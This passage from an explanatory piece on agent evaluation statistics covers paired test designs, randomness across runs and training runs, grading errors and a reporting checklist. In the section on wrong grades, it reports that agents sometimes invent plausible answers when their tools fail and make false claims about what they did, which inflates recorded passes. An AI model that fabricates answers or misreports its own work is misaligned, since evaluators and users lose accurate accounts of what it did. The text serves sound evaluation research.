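|---|---|---|
| **Succeeds in clean test** | 68 | 12 |
| **Fails in clean test** | 2 | 18 |

Success falls from 80 per cent in the clean condition to 70 per cent in the harsh one. Both conditions use the same tasks, so the 95 per cent interval for the fall runs from about 3 to 17 points. With different tasks in each condition, it would run from about −2 to 22, and there might be no fall. Pairing narrows the interval because each task is compared with itself, so differences in difficulty between tasks don't add to the uncertainty. An evaluator testing several agents against noise can give them all the same errors in the same places. For deception,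 the tasks should match but the liar should be free to adapt.

Some outcomes would change even if the task stayed the same. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran language-model agents ten times on the same 500 programming tasks. For each of 12 set-ups, the best and worst runs differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. The results varied even when the models were set to always choose the most likely word, because small numerical differences in the computing system still altered some choices, and the runs then diverged. One agent solved 34.4 per cent of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9 per cent at least once in five attempts, and 15.5 per cent on all five.

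A statistical test can't make up for a lack of repeated runs. If an evaluator runs two agents once each, a significant result may correctly describe those two runs, but *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains that it does not show the methods differ. Running the clean version twice takes little extra effort and helps guard against this mistake, because it shows how many outcomes change without any bad information.

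Claims about a training method also need repeated training runs, because two agents trained in the same way can develop different habits, and testing one for longer does not show how the other behaves. If survival averages about 50 per cent and varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 8 points, testing one agent for 500 episodes estimates the method's average with a standard error of 8.3 points. Splitting the 500 episodes equally among five separately trained agents reduces the standard error to 4.2 points.

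Averages can hide this variation between training runs. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, three training runs of one method had average success rates of 94.6, 95.1 and 94.6 per cent under attack. In each run's worst test setting, the rates were further apart, at 72.5, 75.8 and 84.2 per cent.

### When the grade is wrong

All these calculations take the recorded results as correct. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, checked results from two benchmarks, Agents' Last Exam, which contains long professional tasks, and Terminal-Bench. They asked four questions about each recorded pass:

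- Does the benchmark's grading program give the same result when run again on the saved work?
- Is there evidence that the agent worked out the answer, instead of copying or inventing it?
- Is the agent's own report of what it did free of serious false claims?
- Does the result stay in the same band (pass, partial or fail) over five runs?

Only 19 of 84 passes on Agents' Last Exam and 76 of 180 on Terminal-Bench met all four conditions. The other answers were not necessarily wrong. Some tasks failed the first check because the grading program could not run offline, and the most common problem on Terminal-Bench was that the result changed between runs. But there were also real grading errors on Agents' Last Exam, where between two and nine recorded passes per model became failures when the researchers reran the grading program.

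The tasks can be faulty as well as the grades. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of 50 airline tasks from a popular customer-service benchmark because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24.

Grading errors can distort a comparison even if the grader has the same error rates in both conditions. If it passes 10 per cent of failures and fails 5 per cent of successes, a true fall in the success rate from 90 to 50 per cent appears as a fall from 86.5 to 52.5 per cent, or 34 points instead of 40. The distortion is worse if bad information makes failures harder to detect, for example because agents invent plausible answers when their tools fail. If the grader then passed 30 per cent of failures in the harsh test, the recorded fall would be only 24 points. Checking a random sample of passes and failures by hand, in both conditions, would reveal these errors.

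Lucky passes cause a related error when evaluators keep only the tasks that an agent has already passed. Sediqin and colleagues ran one model five times on each of 87 tasks. It passed 24 at least once but only 12 every time. An agent with a 70 per cent chance of passing each task will fail about 30 per cent of the tasks it passed once when it next attempts them, even in unchanged conditions. Evaluators can remove this false decline by using one set of clean runs to choose the tasks and another as the baseline.

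### What to report

A report of a harsh test should state:

- which agent was tested, including the software around it and whatever is known about its training;
- what information changed, how often and by how much, who or what chose the errors, and how the evaluator confirmed that the task was still solvable;
- how many episodes actually exposed the agent to the bad information, and whether it had trained on that kind;
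- survival and score in both the clean and the harsh test, alongside those of an untrained agent and one with matched training;
- for deception, what the adversary knew about the agent, how long it searched and whether it could adapt;
- the number of tasks, attempts per task and training runs, with intervals for the differences;
- how often a check of the grades found mistakes;
- how much extra work the agent needed to recover and whether it noticed the problem, both of which Xu and colleagues recommend reporting alongside success.
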